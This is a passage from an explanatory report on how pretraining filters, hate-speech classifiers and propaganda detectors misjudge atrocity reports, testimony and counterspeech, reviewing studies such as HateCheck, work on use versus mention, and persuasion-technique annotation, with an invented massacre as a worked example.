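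Rewriting can change the facts. Llama is instructed to mask the problem while keeping the style and content as close to the original as possible. In one sample, a newspaper item reports that John Langston, a Black candidate for Congress in Virginia, said a rival faction "stole votes" cast for him. In the rewrite, the faction "mishandled" the votes. In another sample, an article about racial division of labour in the South, "whites" and "blacks" became "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", so the article no longer described a racial system. By the human annotators' scores, neither passage reached the threshold for rewriting, but the samples still show what happens to passages that do.

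A filter can also remove a report because of other text on the same page. One annotated passage combines an article about the Osage people as "a vanishing race", a story about a horse's grave, and a cable about more than 40,000 destitute Jews who had fled persecution in eastern Europe and were stranded in Germany. The annotators gave the passage a 3 for race because of the Osage article, so a filter that removed the passage would also remove the news about the refugees.

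Other developers have used the labels without the lenient rules. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open Swiss language models, describes filters trained largely on ToxicCommons, with any total score above 0 treated as toxic. A passage scored 1 for violence and 0 for everything else, like the witness's testimony, would count as a toxic example. The developers then removed the highest-scoring 5% of web documents in each of nine languages, regardless of how many were toxic. They exempted collections selected for educational value, which supplied much of the English text, so the filters probably skipped many history pages.

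### What a filtered model knows

The best evidence that such filters discard factual reports of violence comes from web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a filter meant to keep pages that discuss harm and remove those that promote it. It scored 0.91 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall for sexual content, but only 0.51 for hate and violence. Most of its false positives were pages that merely reported an incident, such as a hateful statement or an act of violence. The researchers did not count atrocity reports separately.

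Such errors add up because far more pages report on violence than promote it. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 3.5% of pages in FineWeb, a large web collection, discuss hate or violence and 0.3% promote it. At those rates, a filter that wrongly removed one in ten of the pages discussing hate or violence would lose 0.35% of the collection, which is more than all the pages that promote it.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged. In 16 cases, one reason for keeping the sentence was that it was first-person testimony. The study concerned mentions of gender and regional origin, and the sample favoured sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not a general error rate. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier,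 2025), which combined a survey of 55 technical reports with an experiment, found that filters reduce harmful text but also make groups vulnerable to discrimination more under-represented. Victims of mass violence often belong to such groups.

How much this damages a model's knowledge of history is largely untested. The closest evidence is from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to retrain. It also reports that filtering protects less durably against toxic language or attempts to comply with harmful requests, and suggests that this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise facts. If the same holds for history, a toxicity filter could remove the names and dates of a massacre and still leave a model capable of hate speech.

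The argument for filtering is still serious. Langlais and colleagues point out that many of their public-domain texts are at least 80 years old and don't meet modern ethical standards, and they expect models trained on them to repeat the harmful language. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter that takes the higher of two safety scores to catch as much unsafe text as possible. The filter also discards some harmless pages, which is tolerable if the web has plenty of similar ones.

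Archives don't have that kind of surplus, so Arnett and colleagues consider overcorrection almost as damaging as undercorrection. Removing toxic text may also make a model worse at recognising toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found this, along with poorer answers to questions in most subject areas. In the paper's own experiments, adding posts from the forum 4chan to the training data made models more toxic before correction but, up to a point, less toxic after it. However, forum abuse is a poor stand-in for historical records.

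For atrocity records, a content warning is a better compromise than deletion or rewriting because it leaves the account intact. Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on text with such warnings, so they can't say whether the warnings make its output less harmful.

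## Quoting hatred in order to oppose it

Words like "killed" are harmless, and a better classifier could learn to ignore them. A perpetrator's own words are harder to handle because they are hateful and people who document atrocities have to repeat them. Most research on this problem studies counterspeech, which, like an atrocity report, repeats hatred without endorsing it. But counterspeech openly argues against the hatred, while court records and news reports often quote it without comment.

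### Use and mention

"Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. Gligorić and colleagues, who give this example, concentrate on two kinds of mention: attributing words to somebody else, and discussing the words themselves. People who document atrocities do both. In the invented Orlath case, these three might:

- A prosecutor reads out the commander's order: "Leave no Senni alive."
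- A historian writes that the militia's radio station told listeners to "stamp out the cockroaches" the night before the attack.
- A survivor testifies: "He called me a Senni rat and told me to kneel."

The prosecutor, the historian and the survivor quote the words that the commander and the broadcaster used, and they can't easily leave them out. A paraphrase such as "The commander gave a hostile order" would not prove that he ordered a massacre.

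A classifier has to infer who is speaking from the surrounding words, such as "he called me". The toy model described earlier could not do this, because it gives "Leave no Senni alive" the same weight whoever says it. Quotation marks are only a limited help, because informal writers often omit them and the historian could have put the broadcast into indirect speech.

### Denunciations that score like insults

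Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, built a test that covers this problem. They first interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate. Several worried about counterspeech, and one said that when people quote someone to call that person out, it "will get picked up by the system". The researchers then wrote 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, each with a label that at least four of five annotators agreed on. They ran these on Perspective, on a commercial tool called SiftNinja, and on two BERT models trained on different sets of tweets. This is how often each one gave the right label:

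| Example | Right label | Perspective | BERT (two versions) | SiftNinja |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "[Group] are scum." | hateful | 98.6% | 91.4%, 80.7% | 10.0% |
| "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | not hateful | 15.6% | 26.6%, 32.9% | 79.8% |
| "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | not hateful | 18.4% | 29.1%, 29.8% | 79.4% |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | not hateful | 3.8% | 12.8%, 12.0% | 96.2% |

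Perspective flagged nearly all the insults, but also 84% of the denunciations that quoted them. SiftNinja flagged fewer of the denunciations only because it rarely flagged anything, and it caught only 9% of the hateful cases overall. Perspective did worst on sentences like "No [group] deserves to die", which a human rights organisation might well write in an appeal about a massacre.

The researchers used Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, and a higher threshold would have flagged fewer denunciations. Their test cases averaged nine words, so a quoted insult made up much of the text. The cases covered seven groups, including Muslims and immigrants but not Jews. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides similar tests in ten languages.

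### Paired statements

Gligorić and colleagues studied language models instead of older classifiers, and used replies that people had written to real arguments instead of template sentences. They expected models to confuse use with mention and therefore make mistakes in detecting hate and misinformation. They also expected these mistakes to depend on the group or topic named and on how strongly the writer disagreed. They expected that explaining the distinction to a model would help.

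Their data consisted of pairs of harmful statements and replies opposing them. In one pair, the statement claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. Experts wrote the replies to hateful statements. The replies to misinformation, mostly about COVID-19 vaccines, came from social media users and recruited participants. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run shared by a reply and its statement averaged 3.44 words.

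The researchers first had three OpenAI models classify whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 made the fewest mistakes overall, but it still misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation as using harmful language. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this mistake with only 7% of the replies to hate speech, but it also misclassified 20% of the actual hate speech as only mentioning harmful language.

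They then gave the models and several existing classifiers the practical task of labelling each text as hateful or not.

| Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.56% | 13.33% |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.44% | 77.78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" | 21.11% | 33.33% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" | 20.00% | 36.67% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 17.78% | 26.67% |
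| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.11% | 22.22% |
| GPT-4 | 8.89% | 20.00% |
| Perspective, "insult" | 4.44% | 61.11% |

HateBERT flagged 24% of the counterspeech and 22% of the hate, so it was no better than guessing. GPT-4 did best overall, wrongly flagging 8.89% of the counterspeech. All the percentages fit a test of 90 hateful statements and 90 replies, in which case GPT-4 would have wrongly flagged eight replies. The study gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10%, while a RoBERTa model trained to detect fake news flagged 98%.

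Perspective's "identity attack" score did much better here than in HateCheck, where it flagged more than 80% of the denunciations. The texts probably explain much of the difference. HateCheck's sentences repeat a whole insult and add a few words, while the experts' replies repeat only three or four words and the rest is argument. Jigsaw may also have changed the model between the two tests. If the share of quoted text matters, atrocity reports that consist mainly of quotations, such as a list of inciting broadcasts, are most at risk.

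The evidence that confusing use with mention causes the mistakes is weaker for hate than for misinformation. Across both topics, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mention. For hate alone, the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, a gap that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Even a clear gap would not prove causation, because some texts may be hard to classify in both tasks.

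### Who is named, and how

The error rate varied widely with the group under attack. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.15% of counterspeech where Jews were the target, 9.09% for people of colour, 4.83% for Muslims and 0.76% for migrants. The study also reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 98% of the real hate against Jews but only 54% of the hate against migrants. That model may have been more likely to flag anything about Jews, hateful or not. But it also caught 96% of the hate against disabled people while wrongly flagging only 4% of the counterspeech, so a high detection rate doesn't require many false positives.

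Among replies countering hate, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.57% of those with quotation marks and 7.23% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this difference, because writers who quote word for word tend to repeat more severe language. But these percentages imply only seven replies with quotation marks, two of which GPT-4 got wrong. The result for misinformation (25% against 9.84%) is somewhat firmer because it is based on about twenty replies with quotation marks.

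The study also examined how strongly replies to misinformation disagreed with it, but its text and formulas conflict. According to the text, models made fewer mistakes when replies used blunt words such as "fake" and "lying". According to the formulas that define the two groups of replies, the blunt replies were the ones that models got wrong. If the text is correct, models could make more mistakes with courts and reporters, who usually write in a neutral tone.

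### Explaining the distinction to the model

Gligorić and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no retraining, rewriting GPT-4's instructions in three ways. Adding five worked examples of use and mention cut the false positive rate on counterspeech from 8.89% to 5.02%. Explaining the distinction instead cut it to 5.41%. Combining the explanation and examples with an instruction to reason step by step cut it to 1.55%. Detection of real hate fell from 80% to 77.61%.

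The paragraph of instructions offered a good tradeoff, with far fewer false positives and little loss of detection, though the counts are small. The relative changes the study reports correspond to a fall from 23 false positives to 4, and from 67 detected hateful statements to 65. On misinformation, the same instructions cut GPT-4's false positives from 10.21% to 4.18% and its detection from 91.98% to 89.57%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's detection fell more, with a loss of over a quarter of the misinformation it had previously caught.

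### Remembering the Holocaust and denying it

Some texts that criticise hatred get high scores without quoting anything. In the pair of German sentences from Mihaljević and Steffen mentioned earlier, the first called the Holocaust "unique in its contempt for humanity" and in its consequences for the world. Perspective scored it 0.93 for "identity attack" and 0.79 for toxicity, but gave "The Holocaust did not happen" only 0.07 and 0.13. The first sentence is close to an atrocity report, and labelling it correctly doesn't require understanding quotation.

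Group names seem to be part of the reason. Mihaljević and Steffen added "#Juden" ("#Jews") to the end of 679 posts that expressed or discussed antisemitism, and the average "identity attack" score rose by 0.2. Scores for posts of more than 2,000 characters hardly changed, which would fit the undocumented limit of 501 characters mentioned earlier. The researchers also replaced words for Jews in 89 openly antisemitic posts with "globalist", a common code word. The number scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 69 to 49, although the posts were as hostile as before.

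*Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* (Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević, 2024) found the same pattern in about 57,000 comments in English, French and German. Among comments that experts had judged not to be antisemitic, the median "identity attack" score was 0.15 for those that didn't mention Jews or Israel and 0.59 for those that did. The second figure is higher than the median for antisemitic comments that mentioned neither, which was 0.49. This comparison doesn't show that the words caused the higher scores, but the hashtag experiment makes that likely.

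Perspective can also score each sentence of a comment separately, and Steffen and colleagues give some examples. "Stop evicting and killing Palestinians" scored 0.88. A sentence crediting Israel's missile defences with preventing more civilian deaths scored 0.84, while one accusing Hamas of attacking civilians scored 0.23. The researchers suspect that the words "killing" and "killed" raise the scores, perhaps in combination with the name of a group. These examples are hand-picked, and the researchers call for a systematic test.

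### Counterspeech that really is rude

A high toxicity score for counterspeech is not always a mistake. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to newcomers in 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. On average, Perspective's toxicity scores were 88% higher for counterspeech replies than for replies that were neither counterspeech nor hate.

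The researchers knew of Gligorić's work and checked whether quotation could explain the scores. They deleted block quotes from the counterspeech, replaced common slurs with the word "person", and scored it again. The averages barely changed. Their examples suggest that the replies themselves were rude. One reads "ok incel" and another calls the newcomer a dipshit. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness, so high scores for replies like these were correct.

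This is good evidence that quotations and slurs did not account for the average in these forums. It is weaker evidence about individual texts, because a few badly misjudged quotations would barely change an average over thousands of replies. The check did not remove quotations within a sentence, paraphrases or the names of groups. The language model that identified the counterspeech was right only about 81% of the time at the setting the researchers used.

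An atrocity report is more like the experts' counterspeech that Gligorić and colleagues used than like these replies. Such a report insults nobody and may quote at length, so rudeness is unlikely to explain a high toxicity score.

Hickey and colleagues also give a reason to care about wrongly removed counterspeech. Newcomers who posted hate and received a counterspeech reply were about 2 percentage points less likely to post in another discussion in the same forum. The effect remained when the researchers looked only at non-toxic counterspeech. They can't tell whether the newcomers changed their minds or just went elsewhere.

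### Newer models

All the language models that Gligorić and colleagues tested are now obsolete, and their error rates should not stand in for those of current models. There seems to be no independent repeat of the paired test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. (Audits of commercial services, such as *Lost in Moderation* (2025), come up in a later section.)

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, one of two studies from 2026 that come closest to this topic, examines hate-speech detection on tweets in several languages and reports that models still misclassified tweets that quoted or mentioned hate.

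For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote 416 sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. Most come in pairs that share a subject and often a slur, but have opposite labels. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so it can't do well by flagging every slur or none. The best of the simple classifiers they trained got 82% of the slur pairs right. On the full set, the classifier with the highest overall accuracy wrongly flagged 32% of the counterspeech.

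A leading language model, which the researchers don't name, labelled all 416 sentences correctly. But this model had helped write the test and had information about how it worked, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat the result as an upper limit. They supply a program for testing other models but have not run it. The perfect score does at least show that the labels are consistent enough for a capable model to follow.

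The labels create a problem for atrocity reports. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's main example, "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" counts as harmless, but "She was called [slur]" counts as misogynistic. The second sentence only reports that somebody else used the slur, as the Orlath survivor does with "He called me a Senni rat". The language model marked two templates of this kind as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it, but still gave them the expected label. A model could therefore score 100% on this test and still flag testimony.

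### From counterspeech to history and journalism

That example suggests the main difference between counterspeech and atrocity reports: counterspeech says that the hatred is wrong, while a reporter may write only that the commander called the Senni rats, and trust readers to draw the conclusion. Gligorić and colleagues note that journalists, teachers, lawyers and people giving testimony also need to mention harmful language, but they did not test any of these uses. Their improved instructions tell the model that a text which merely mentions hate is not hateful "when debunking", and the examples all show writers who object to what they repeat. Anyone who wanted to protect the prosecutor and the survivor would have to add reporting, evidence and testimony to the instructions and retest them.

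In a book, a hateful quotation can also be far from the author's objection to it. A nine-word denunciation contains both the insult and the objection, but a historian may identify a radio station once and then quote its broadcasts for two pages. If a filter splits the book into passages before scoring it, some passages will contain only the broadcaster's words. HateCheck does not test cases that depend on context outside the text, and the paired statements are also short.

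Atrocity reports combine hateful quotations, the names of persecuted groups and words for killing, problems that most of these studies examine separately. But a long article with one quoted slur gives a model far more evidence of the author's purpose than a single sentence does. Classifiers probably make more errors on bare quotations from perpetrators than on counterspeech, and may make fewer on ordinary journalism, but no study here measures either.

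### Hostile speakers who quote

People who agree with hateful words can also quote them. Someone might post: "I'm only passing on what the commander said, that the Senni are rats. Funny how nobody has proved him wrong." The poster mentions the word "rats" by attributing it to someone else, but still endorses it. Gligorić and colleagues accept that speakers can use mention to hide their intentions, and that the remedy they propose might let through harmful content in the form of counterspeech. They also note that people disagree about whether mentioning some slurs is ever acceptable, and that the answer can depend on who is speaking.

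The small loss in detection they measured does not resolve this objection. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 statements and found no mentions in the harmful ones. The test therefore contained little or no hate disguised as quotation, so it can't show how much of it GPT-4 would have missed. Some people would certainly try to disguise hate this way. Mihaljević and Steffen cite research on far-right users who replaced slurs with innocent-looking words in response to the project behind Perspective.

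The objection defeats a rule that exempts everything between quotation marks. It is much weaker against a rule based on the writer's stance, because the sneer about nobody proving the commander wrong shows that the writer agrees with him. A capable model could plausibly catch that, though it would need testing on such posts.

A quotation without commentary is harder to classify. A war crimes archive and an admirer of the commander could both post "Leave no Senni alive" with only his name and the date. The two posts would be identical, so a classifier that sees only the text must give them the same score. To treat them differently, a platform has to know who posted the order and where, or ask the archive to add a sentence explaining why it posted the order.

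## Manipulation detectors that do not ask whether a claim is true

A report that quotes nobody can still trigger classifiers that look for propaganda or manipulation. Most of these detectors look for persuasion techniques, whether or not a text's claims are true. That is reasonable for studying rhetoric, but it discredits accurate reports of atrocities when people treat the labels as evidence of dishonesty.

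### From news outlets to single phrases

Developers trained early propaganda detectors on articles labelled by outlet. If a website had a reputation for propaganda, they labelled everything on it as propaganda, including its ordinary news. Da San Martino and colleagues wanted to label specific passages instead. They first considered crowdworkers, but found that people rarely saw propaganda in texts they agreed with. So they hired professional annotators, who spent 395 hours on 451 articles and marked 7,485 examples of 18 propaganda techniques. About a third were loaded language.

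The researchers left out card stacking, which means presenting only the facts that favour one side, because annotators would have had to consult other sources to recognise it.

Some of their published examples raise the problem of use and mention again, because they label articles for techniques used by the people quoted. One example of "repetition" comes from an article reporting that Farrakhan, an American preacher, repeatedly called Jews "Satan". One example of a slogan is "BUILD THE WALL!", in a sentence reporting that Trump tweeted it. Training on such examples does little to teach a model to distinguish the Orlath commander's use of "rats" from a prosecutor's quotation of it.

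### The European Commission's guidelines

*News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) expanded the list of persuasion techniques to 23 and gave annotators detailed instructions. The work was preparation for adding automatic detection of these techniques to Europe Media Monitor, the European Commission's system for collecting news from many countries. More than 35 people helped annotate about 1,000 documents in six languages. They also classed each article as reporting, opinion or satire, but reporting could still receive technique labels.

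Under the guidelines, emotional words count as loaded language only if they are used to convince an audience that an argument is valid or true. One example is "invasion". "Russian invasion" is more loaded, but "of Ukraine" adds no emotion, so annotators should leave it out. "Invasion" is also the accurate word for what Russia did in 2022, while the Russian government's phrase, "special military operation", is less emotional and less accurate. By the same reasoning, "massacre" could count as loaded language even when strong evidence supports it.

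The general rules for marking techniques include these:

- Do not confuse the task with fact-checking. A claim can be true and still contain a technique.
- Do not use outside knowledge to decide whether a passage contains a technique.
- Keep your own emotions and opinions out of it.
- If in doubt, do not annotate.
- Do not look for techniques that are not there, since some articles contain none.

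The last two rules protect plain reporting. The ban on outside knowledge is less helpful because it keeps annotators from recognising the calm Orlath denial as minimisation, so they have to leave it unmarked under the rule about doubt. The denial could end up with no labels while the accurate report gets one for using the word "massacre".

Piskorski and colleagues found that annotators with experience in journalism or fact-checking tended to start checking claims, and recommend correcting this early in the training.

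Several other examples in the guidelines resemble sentences that people write about atrocities. The guidelines list "Never again", in Russian, as a slogan. They label a French sentence calling Putin's offensive unacceptable under international law as an appeal to values, so a statement that a massacre violated the laws of war might be one too. They also classify a sentence accusing Putin of using fear to justify the war as an attack on reputation, which means that describing somebody else's manipulation can itself count as a persuasion technique. The sentence condemning the Orlath commander for incitement follows the same pattern.

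### A massacre report, word by word

Applied strictly, the definitions would clear most of an accurate report. Here is a longer invented report about Orlath:

"Militiamen massacred 140 Senni villagers in Orlath on Tuesday, two survivors said. The dead included 31 children. 'My daughter called for me until the shooting stopped,' one survivor said. Families in the next village fear they will be attacked too."

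The appeal to fear means promoting or rejecting an idea by making people afraid. Piskorski and colleagues stress that words about fear are not enough, because the text must also justify something, at least implicitly. The appeal to pity was added later, in a list of 25 techniques for a 2025 competition on Slavic languages. *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task* defines it as evoking pity, sympathy, compassion or guilt to distract people from the evidence, so that they accept a conclusion based on emotion alone. Its example is an argument that a jury must acquit a defendant because he has ten children at home.

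| Words in the report | Loaded language | Appeal to fear | Appeal to pity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "massacred" | arguable: strong emotion, but no argument to support | no | no |
| "140 Senni villagers" | no | no | no |
| "two survivors said" | no | no | no |
| "31 children" | no | no | no: the number is evidence |
| "My daughter called for me" | no | no | no: testimony is evidence too |
| "fear that they will be attacked" | no | no: nothing is proposed | no |

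Only "massacred" might count as loaded language. It has the emotional force the definition requires, but the definition also requires a persuasive purpose, and the report isn't arguing for anything. An annotator following the "invasion" example would probably mark it anyway.

Suppose the report also said, "The government must protect the other Senni villages before the militia returns." The facts would be the same, but the label "appeal to fear" would now fit because the villagers' fear would support a proposal. An annotator might also decide that the report includes the daughter's cries to win support for the proposal. A human rights group's appeal is therefore more likely to receive these labels than a news agency's report of the same killings.

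Trained models may not follow such distinctions. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, July 2026) presents about 7,400 labelled examples from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian social media. The researchers trained a simple classifier whose only input was sequences of three to five characters from passages already known to contain a technique. For loaded language, its F1 (a combined score for precision and recall) was 0.68 in Polish and 0.60 in Bulgarian. The score was much lower in Russian, which had less data. For appeals to fear and pity, F1 was no higher than 0.15 in any of the three languages.

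This suggests that a model can learn to detect loaded language largely from vocabulary, without information about why the words were used. Recognising an appeal to pity requires judging whether emotion has replaced evidence, which fragments of words don't show. A model that relies on vocabulary would probably flag "massacred" in a news report as readily as in a speech.

### Ukrainian wartime Telegram

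The UNLP 2025 competition applied ten of these techniques to posts from Telegram, the main source of information for 44% of Ukrainians during the war. According to *Hidden Persuasion*, which describes an entry that came second in identifying techniques, the dataset contained more than 9,500 posts in Ukrainian and Russian, and 68% of them carried the label "manipulative". These are the entry's results on the 5,735 test posts:

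| Technique | Posts containing it | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loaded language | 2,959 | 0.78 |
| Cherry picking | 768 | 0.47 |
| Glittering generalities (vague praise words such as "freedom") | 723 | 0.64 |
| Euphoria (using good news to boost morale) | 695 | 0.55 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | 695 | 0.33 |
| Fear, uncertainty and doubt | 576 | 0.53 |
| Appeal to fear | 449 | 0.45 |
| Bandwagon ("others are doing it") | 236 | 0.22 |
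| Whataboutism | 235 | 0.30 |
| Straw man | 207 | 0.29 |

Loaded language was by far the most common technique and the one the model detected best. But it appeared in 52% of the test posts, so a program that gave every post this label would have an F1 of 0.68. The model's F1 was 0.78, only 0.10 higher.

The paper describes manipulation in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its introduction defines it as the intentional use of language to influence beliefs, emotions or attitudes "without providing clear factual support". Its review of earlier research gives the goal as detecting manipulative narratives "regardless of the factual support of the claim", and contrasts this with fact-checking.

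One way to reconcile them is to separate whether a claim is supported from whether it is true. A post can be true without offering any evidence, so a detector could look for missing evidence without checking the claim. But such a detector would still count many accurate posts as manipulative. Someone who writes "They have just hit the maternity ward, the monsters" may be an eyewitness with no time to find a source.

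The labels don't follow even this reading. The competition's definition of loaded language requires emotional words and an intention to influence, and a post with excellent evidence can have both. Only two of the ten definitions refer to missing or selective facts. One is glittering generalities, or stirring up emotion without specific information or arguments. The other is cherry picking, or selecting facts that support a hypothesis and ignoring counterarguments. Cherry picking is close to card stacking, which Da San Martino and colleagues had excluded because it requires outside sources, but the contestants had only the posts.

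The second-place model combined a language model's predictions with features such as the post's similarity to known manipulative phrases, its word count, and whether it contained links. None of these indicates whether a claim is true. The 68% therefore can't be read as the share of false posts, and *Hidden Persuasion* doesn't report how many posts were accurate reports of attacks.

### Annotators and language models disagree

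People often disagree about where these techniques occur. Da San Martino and colleagues had the two annotators in each pair work separately. Their agreement on both passage and technique was only 0.24 for one pair and 0.28 for the other, on a strict measure where 1 is perfect, mainly because one annotator marked passages that the other didn't. After discussion, the teams kept 53% of the passages that only one annotator had marked. So whether "massacre" gets a label in the training data may depend on who read the article.

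For *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) asked three people to choose the main technique in each of 355 tweets that earlier annotators had labelled as Russian propaganda. All three chose the same technique for only 7.6% of the tweets. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose only to 0.21 when they chose among three broad categories.

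In a second round, a language model marked suspicious passages and suggested techniques before annotators chose the labels. Agreement rose to 0.59 for techniques and 0.61 for categories, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41. The higher agreement doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because annotators who see the same suggestions may make the same mistakes. The second round also used different tweets and one new annotator.

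The experiment also produced a little evidence about false positives. The model found no propaganda in 94 of the 4,534 tweets that people had earlier labeled as propaganda. The researchers read these 94 and decided that 30 did contain fairly clear propaganda, but that most of the others were news reports, discussions or opinion pieces that people had mislabeled.

Language models used alone have done poorly. Jose and Greenstadt (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six of the 18 techniques. GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.16, while an older specialised model scored 0.67. The gap may be exaggerated, because the older model came from a 2020 competition and its score probably comes from an easier task there, in which contestants received the relevant passage and only had to name the technique.

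Many of the language models' errors were false positives. With one set of instructions, GPT-3.5 found 52% of the exaggerations and minimisations that annotators had marked, but only 6% of its flags were correct. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of these false positives could be real examples that the annotators missed, which is plausible because they often overlooked examples.

The 2026 Slavic study tested five somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six broad groups of techniques. Without worked examples, their F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. These models are small or outdated, and the leading models of late 2026 may do much better, but someone would still have to decide whether an accurate word like "massacre" should count as manipulation.

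### News about the war in Gaza

The evidence closest to atrocity reports comes from FIGNEWS 2024, a project in which teams wrote their own guidelines and annotated Facebook posts about the war in Gaza. The organisers selected 15,000 popular posts in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi from verified accounts (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024, *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*). The posts covered ten key moments, including the attack of October 7, 2023, and the bombing of the Jabalia refugee camp. Annotators saw each post's text and machine translations of it, but not its date or who had posted it. Six teams labelled whether posts were propaganda.

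*Sina at FigNews 2024* (Duaibes, Jaber and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team, made up of ten law students at Birzeit University in the West Bank, labelled 31% of 10,800 posts as propaganda. Their guidelines, unlike the European Commission's, define propaganda as misleading ideas or statements that distort the truth or omit facts. The team also added a label for propaganda that "must be deleted" because it endangers people, and gave it to 1,274 posts, or 12%.

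Duaibes and colleagues admit that some of these posts did not deserve deletion. Their example is a post announcing that Israeli forces were "causing massive destruction in Gaza" in response to a terrorist attack by Hamas. They still consider it propaganda but don't explain why. Nothing in the post seems misleading, unless "in response to" counts as an excuse for the destruction.

Another team labelled a post about 13 freed Israeli hostages as propaganda, saying it used emotion instead of a logical explanation to influence people. The post began "FREE AT LAST", described the hostages as women, teenagers and children, and mentioned that Hamas had devastated the kibbutz where many of them lived. The team classed a notice of an Israeli soldier's death as not propaganda because it was factual and balanced. Both posts reported facts, but the one about the hostages was more emotional.

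The Birzeit students judged a post by what it said itself, not by what it quoted, a rule that would help many atrocity reports. They accepted a post as unbiased when it quoted an Israeli army statement about Hamas without adding commentary. The rule's weakness is that an account could spread propaganda by quoting it.

Agreement between annotators varied widely. Duaibes and colleagues report an average of 0.70 between pairs of students on propaganda, while *Narrative Navigators at FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task* reports 0.13 within its own team. Each team's average agreement with the other teams was between 0.12 and 0.22. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the guidelines differed, and Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that annotators and organisers might take a side in an ongoing war. A detector trained on one team's labels could therefore give very different results from one trained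 on another's.

None of these projects checked which posts were true and then counted how many of those received a propaganda label. No published study seems to have tested a propaganda or persuasion detector on accurate atrocity reports, so the false positive rate on such reports is unknown.

### Why the designers leave truth out

True statements can manipulate people, which gives the designers a good argument for ignoring truth. Suppose a politician says, "They killed 140 of us in Orlath. Drive them out of every village before they come for your children." A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with this, because the first sentence is accurate and the second is a demand, which can't be true or false. A detector that recognises appeals to fear could still flag the speech.

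They can also reply that labelling a technique doesn't mean accusing anyone of lying or of doing anything wrong. The Commission's guidelines describe persuasion techniques as tools for influencing opinions or encouraging action. Their examples include a passage from Martin Luther King's 1963 speech calling for racial justice. The guidelines label it, accurately and without criticizing King, as an "appeal to time" because he insists that the moment to act is now.

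This is a convincing defence of the labels, but the designers' own vocabulary weakens it. The guidelines place loaded language in a group called "manipulative wording" and describe it as a fallacy. The name for the whole list has also changed, from "propaganda techniques" (Da San Martino and colleagues) to "persuasion techniques" (the Commission) and "manipulation techniques" (the Telegram competition). The definition of loaded language hardly changed, so the same emotional word can count as evidence of propaganda, persuasion or manipulation, depending on which list a developer uses.

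### From "loaded language" to "manipulative"

Marking "massacred" in the Orlath report as loaded language is defensible. A product or reader that concludes from this label that the report is manipulative is misusing a sound label, as described in the first section. Retraining the model to find emotional words more accurately would not prevent this mistake.

Some researchers encourage this step. Da San Martino and colleagues suggest using technique labels to explain to readers why a system judged an article to be propagandistic. The 2026 Slavic study cites work that used the techniques to improve the detection of disinformation. The techniques could well help on average, if they are more common in disinformation than in accurate reporting. But an average improvement is little evidence that a system will classify a massacre report correctly, because such a report contains emotional words due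 to its subject.

If detecting one technique is enough to label an article manipulative, long articles are especially likely to be mislabeled. The articles that Da San Martino and colleagues took from non-propagandistic outlets averaged 34 lines. Suppose a detector wrongly marks 3% of harmless sentences and its errors are independent. The chance that it marks at least one sentence in a harmless 34-sentence article is 1 − 0.97³⁴, or about 64%.

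The choice of training articles could make this worse. Piskorski and colleagues wanted mostly polarised texts rich in persuasion techniques, so they searched for articles that supported or attacked controversial people. This is an efficient way to collect examples, but the resulting training data includes relatively little of the plain reporting that a model should not flag.

Sahitaj and colleagues propose adding real-time fact-checking to propaganda detection. This would help with the Orlath denial and could stop a system from treating a well-documented massacre as disinformation. But it would not remove the loaded-language label, which applies to true statements too. On the day after a massacre, two survivors may be the only source, with nothing to check their account against. A system that treated unconfirmed reports as probably false would penalise the first people to report the killings.

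### Media bias and fake news

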